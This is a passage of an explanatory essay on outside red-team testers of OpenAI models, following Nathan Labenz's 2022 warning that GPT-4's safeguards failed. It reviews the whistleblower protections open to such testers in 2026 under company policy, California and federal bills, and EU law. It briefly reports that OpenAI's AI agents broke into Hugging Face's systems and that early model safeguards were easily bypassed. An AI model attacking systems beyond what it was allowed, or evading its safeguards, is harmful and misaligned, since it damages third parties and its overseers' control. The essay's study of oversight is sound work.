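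All this counts against the idea that the directors fired Altman to slow OpenAI down, but it is compatible with Labenz's view, which was about candour. A director who catches a chief executive giving false information about a safety review has reason to distrust him, whatever their view on the pace of AI development. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led to the firing. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board had meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

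Labenz's warning may still have contributed to the board's doubts about Altman. A director who had heard from a tester that the safeguards were failing had more reason to check what Altman said about safety approvals. But Labenz has not named the director, who may have left before the vote, as three of the nine board members did. The director also seems to have accepted the program team's low opinion of Labenz. Hagey's list of grievances, as Mowshowitz gives it, does not include a warning from a tester.

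Labenz's friends had sent him to the board because it had authority over OpenAI's management. When the directors used their greatest power and fired Altman, the staff's threat to leave forced them to back down. Labenz concluded that the employees were now the last check on the company. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been willing to wreck it, and he faults the directors for failing to explain themselves. But Labenz had asked for far less than a dismissal. A director could have done what he asked without a board vote and without giving anyone at OpenAI a reason to quit.

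## What an outside tester with a safety concern can do now

Labenz ended his November 2023 essay with proposals for future testers. He hoped that organisations testing models for the leading companies would write protections into their agreements. He wanted the government to establish that a company can't cut off a red team for reporting concerns. He also suggested that developers of the largest models, those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, could keep their methods secret but would have to let the public test each model during training.

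He suggested the last idea because companies had promised outsiders access but tended to keep the findings under nondisclosure agreements. He thought the public had a right to know what the most advanced systems could do, and that finding out would take many people working over time.

Public testing would have solved Labenz's problem, because OpenAI could not have contained a finding that thousands of people could reproduce. But GPT-4-early would help users plan mass violence, and opening a much stronger model to the public at the same stage of development would give everyone access to whatever harmful abilities it had. It would also show competitors how far ahead a developer was. Labenz opposed releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download.

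The other two proposals matter more to a single tester. Suppose that in December 2026 an American who doesn't work for OpenAI tests one of its unreleased models without pay. Like Labenz, he finds that the safeguards fail within minutes and that the staff won't tell him whether the company has a plan.

### Before signing anything

Labenz never signed a nondisclosure agreement, but testers today should expect to be asked to sign one and should negotiate first. They could ask for four things Labenz didn't have: a named contact senior to the program team, permission to consult a lawyer and an outside expert, a written reason if the company ends their access, and an explanation of what they may publish once the model is out.

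A lone volunteer has less bargaining power than an organisation, since OpenAI can choose somebody else. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI then let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), their report helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Outside evaluators can therefore make unflattering findings public. But METR and Redwood had only six days, and they called their own investigation "brief". OpenAI was also under public pressure after the attack, which it would not be during routine testing of an unreleased model.

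### OpenAI's own reporting route

OpenAI now has a written procedure for concerns like Labenz's. It first published one in October 2024, after former employees revealed that it had used agreements forbidding them to criticise the company. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), applies to "OpenAI Personnel", which includes employees, interns and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". An unpaid tester seems to fit that description. However, OpenAI (2026) described the policy as protecting employees' rights when it announced the revision, so a tester should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the policy covers him.

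His concern would qualify, since the policy's examples include inadequate safeguards against known misuse and gaps in red-teaming. He could take it to OpenAI's Compliance team or use a reporting line that accepts anonymous messages. Anonymity may not help him much, because only a few dozen people might have seen the failure he describes.

Compliance would then check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, which is close to what Labenz wanted checked in 2022. The team can pass a concern to senior management or to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. It can also conclude that the right people have already dealt with the matter. It promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when its review is over, so that person could go through the whole process without learning whether OpenAI has a plan.

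The policy forbids any adverse action against people for raising concerns in good faith, so removing a tester for that reason would break it. In its review, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Koch's nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), judged the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. But AIWI found no binding language that would make the promise not to retaliate enforceable beyond what the law already requires, no right of appeal, and no way for a dissatisfied person to go directly to the board committee.

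### Whom the laws protect

Anyone may write to a government official about a dangerous model. Whistleblower laws add protection from retaliation, but each law defines whom it covers.

The main American law on this is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models above the computing threshold Labenz had proposed. It protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, these are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A volunteer tester does this kind of work but isn't covered, because he isn't an employee.

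San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill covered contractors and board members until legislators narrowed the definition in early September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that AI companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming, and that organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation.

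SB 53 might not have protected even an employee with Labenz's exact worry. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and Labenz's warning was about models that did not yet exist. An employee who found the same weak safeguards on a far more capable model today would have a stronger case. That employee could also report any failure by OpenAI to follow its own published safety framework, which would violate SB 53. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 leaves in place California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking, including employees SB 53 does not cover.

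One part of SB 53 might have helped Labenz indirectly. The largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and tell the company's directors about the reports every quarter. If OpenAI's staff had been filing such reports in 2022, a director would have been less likely to hear about failing safeguards only from a volunteer.

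Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, *SB 1047*, a year earlier. Its definition of "employee" included contractors and "unpaid advisors" involved in assessing the risk of critical harm, which describes Labenz well. The bill would have barred a developer from punishing him for telling California's attorney general or labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have given him an anonymous channel inside the company. But its own ban on retaliation covered disclosures to those two officials, so it would not clearly have protected a private conversation with a director. Labenz would also have had to argue that GPT-4 itself was dangerous enough.

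The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill, would set a lower bar for the danger. It would let a person report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could tell a regulator, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act, and no contract could take away that right. If the company punished them for reporting, they could seek reinstatement, which for a tester might mean regaining access to the model.

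The bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" for the work, so it would probably have covered the paid members of the GPT-4 red team but not Labenz. A tester could argue that free access to a valuable model is a form of pay, but relying on that argument would be foolish. If the bill passes, asking for a small fee might protect the tester better.

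The AI whistleblower bill has not moved far. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 its sponsors offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The amendment was still waiting for a vote in late August. The House has been slow with AI legislation in general. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

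Europe protects the widest range of people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, board members and volunteers, among others, according to an appendix to OpenAI's policy. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the directive would extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. In limited circumstances the directive also protects people who go public, for instance if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they reported the problem and nobody acted in time. A volunteer who tested a model for OpenAI in Ireland could have a real claim, but an American who tested one from home for the company in California would struggle to show that European law applies to him.

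### Where to get advice

Labenz says he would have loved to have AIWI's support in 2022. He now volunteers for it and gives it small donations, so he isn't a neutral judge of its work, but its services match the problem he had. Through Third Opinion, launched in late 2024, insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information or where they work. AIWI also puts people in touch with lawyers who work for free, and can sometimes help pay for a legal case.

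Many insiders seem to need this. In an AIWI survey, about half of respondents doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Third Opinion would have given Labenz some of the help he got from his friends. He could have asked, without naming the company or the model, whether it was normal for a safety version to fail against simple tricks a few months before release. It would have helped less with his larger worry, which depended on how capable GPT-4 was. He could hardly have described that in 2022 without revealing that some company had a model far better than anything public.

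AIWI's main advice is to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious, even inside the company. It cites research that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so the figure doesn't show that doing so is riskier than going outside. Koch says that more than 70% of those who went to the US securities regulator had first raised their concern at work. The advice is still sound for an unpaid tester, who has so little legal protection that he needs to know exactly what his agreement allows.

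### How Labenz's steps would fare

If a tester in December 2026 repeated what Labenz did, OpenAI's policy would probably protect his reports to the program team. It would also protect a complaint that reached the board through Compliance. Protection for privately approaching a single director is less certain, because the policy does not list directors among the people to contact. No American whistleblower law now in force clearly protects an unpaid tester from being removed from the program for any of these steps.

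A tester who described the model to friends or a newspaper would still be unprotected. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so the company could remove the tester for the same reason it gave Labenz.

The biggest improvement is OpenAI's promise, now in its policy, that people may report to a government agency or to Congress without telling the company first. Labenz considered making such a report but didn't. The policy also refers people to the California attorney general's hotline, so a tester today at least knows where to write. However, LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

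### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI's leaders publicly supported outside testing in September 2026. On 12 September Altman said giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator as one of its four commitments. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests nobody could enforce it in court.

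Two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

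Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They say they don't believe they ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes.

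OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promises to outside auditors. In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but without those details outsiders can't weigh its account against the researchers'.

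Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. It is doubtful that the three count as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private organisations or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

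These were employees who worked under written policies, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job, whereas Labenz was a volunteer who knew OpenAI did not want him to talk. But both disputes are about whether a breach of confidence was the company's real reason for removing someone who worked on safety. In each, OpenAI set the rules, decided someone had broken them, and kept most of the evidence.

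### Secrecy and independence

OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. It says it forbids revealing trade secrets partly because its technology matters to national security. Another reason for secrecy is that outside testing depends on it. A company's safety plans and internal records could help a competitor or an attacker, so the company would show testers less if it could not remove a tester who talked. Labenz wanted to hear OpenAI's plan for controlling future models, and no company would share that with people free to repeat it.

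A tester whom a company can remove at any time is a poor check on that company. He has a reason to soften his findings, as does an organisation that hopes to be invited back, so readers can't tell whether a favourable report reflects the model or the tester's wish to keep access. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

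Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern different kinds of disclosure. OpenAI needs to be able to remove a tester who describes an unreleased model to friends or reporters, but it has no comparable need to remove one who goes to its own directors or to a government agency that can keep a secret. Labenz's proposed rule against cutting off red teams would be reasonable if it covered only reports to the directors or to such an agency.

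The hard cases are those like Labenz's, in which a tester does both within a few weeks. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The same rule for outside testers would have forced OpenAI to produce its evidence about Labenz, and OpenAI might well have won. The rule would not stop a company from never inviting a troublesome tester again, so developers should not be the only ones who choose testers.
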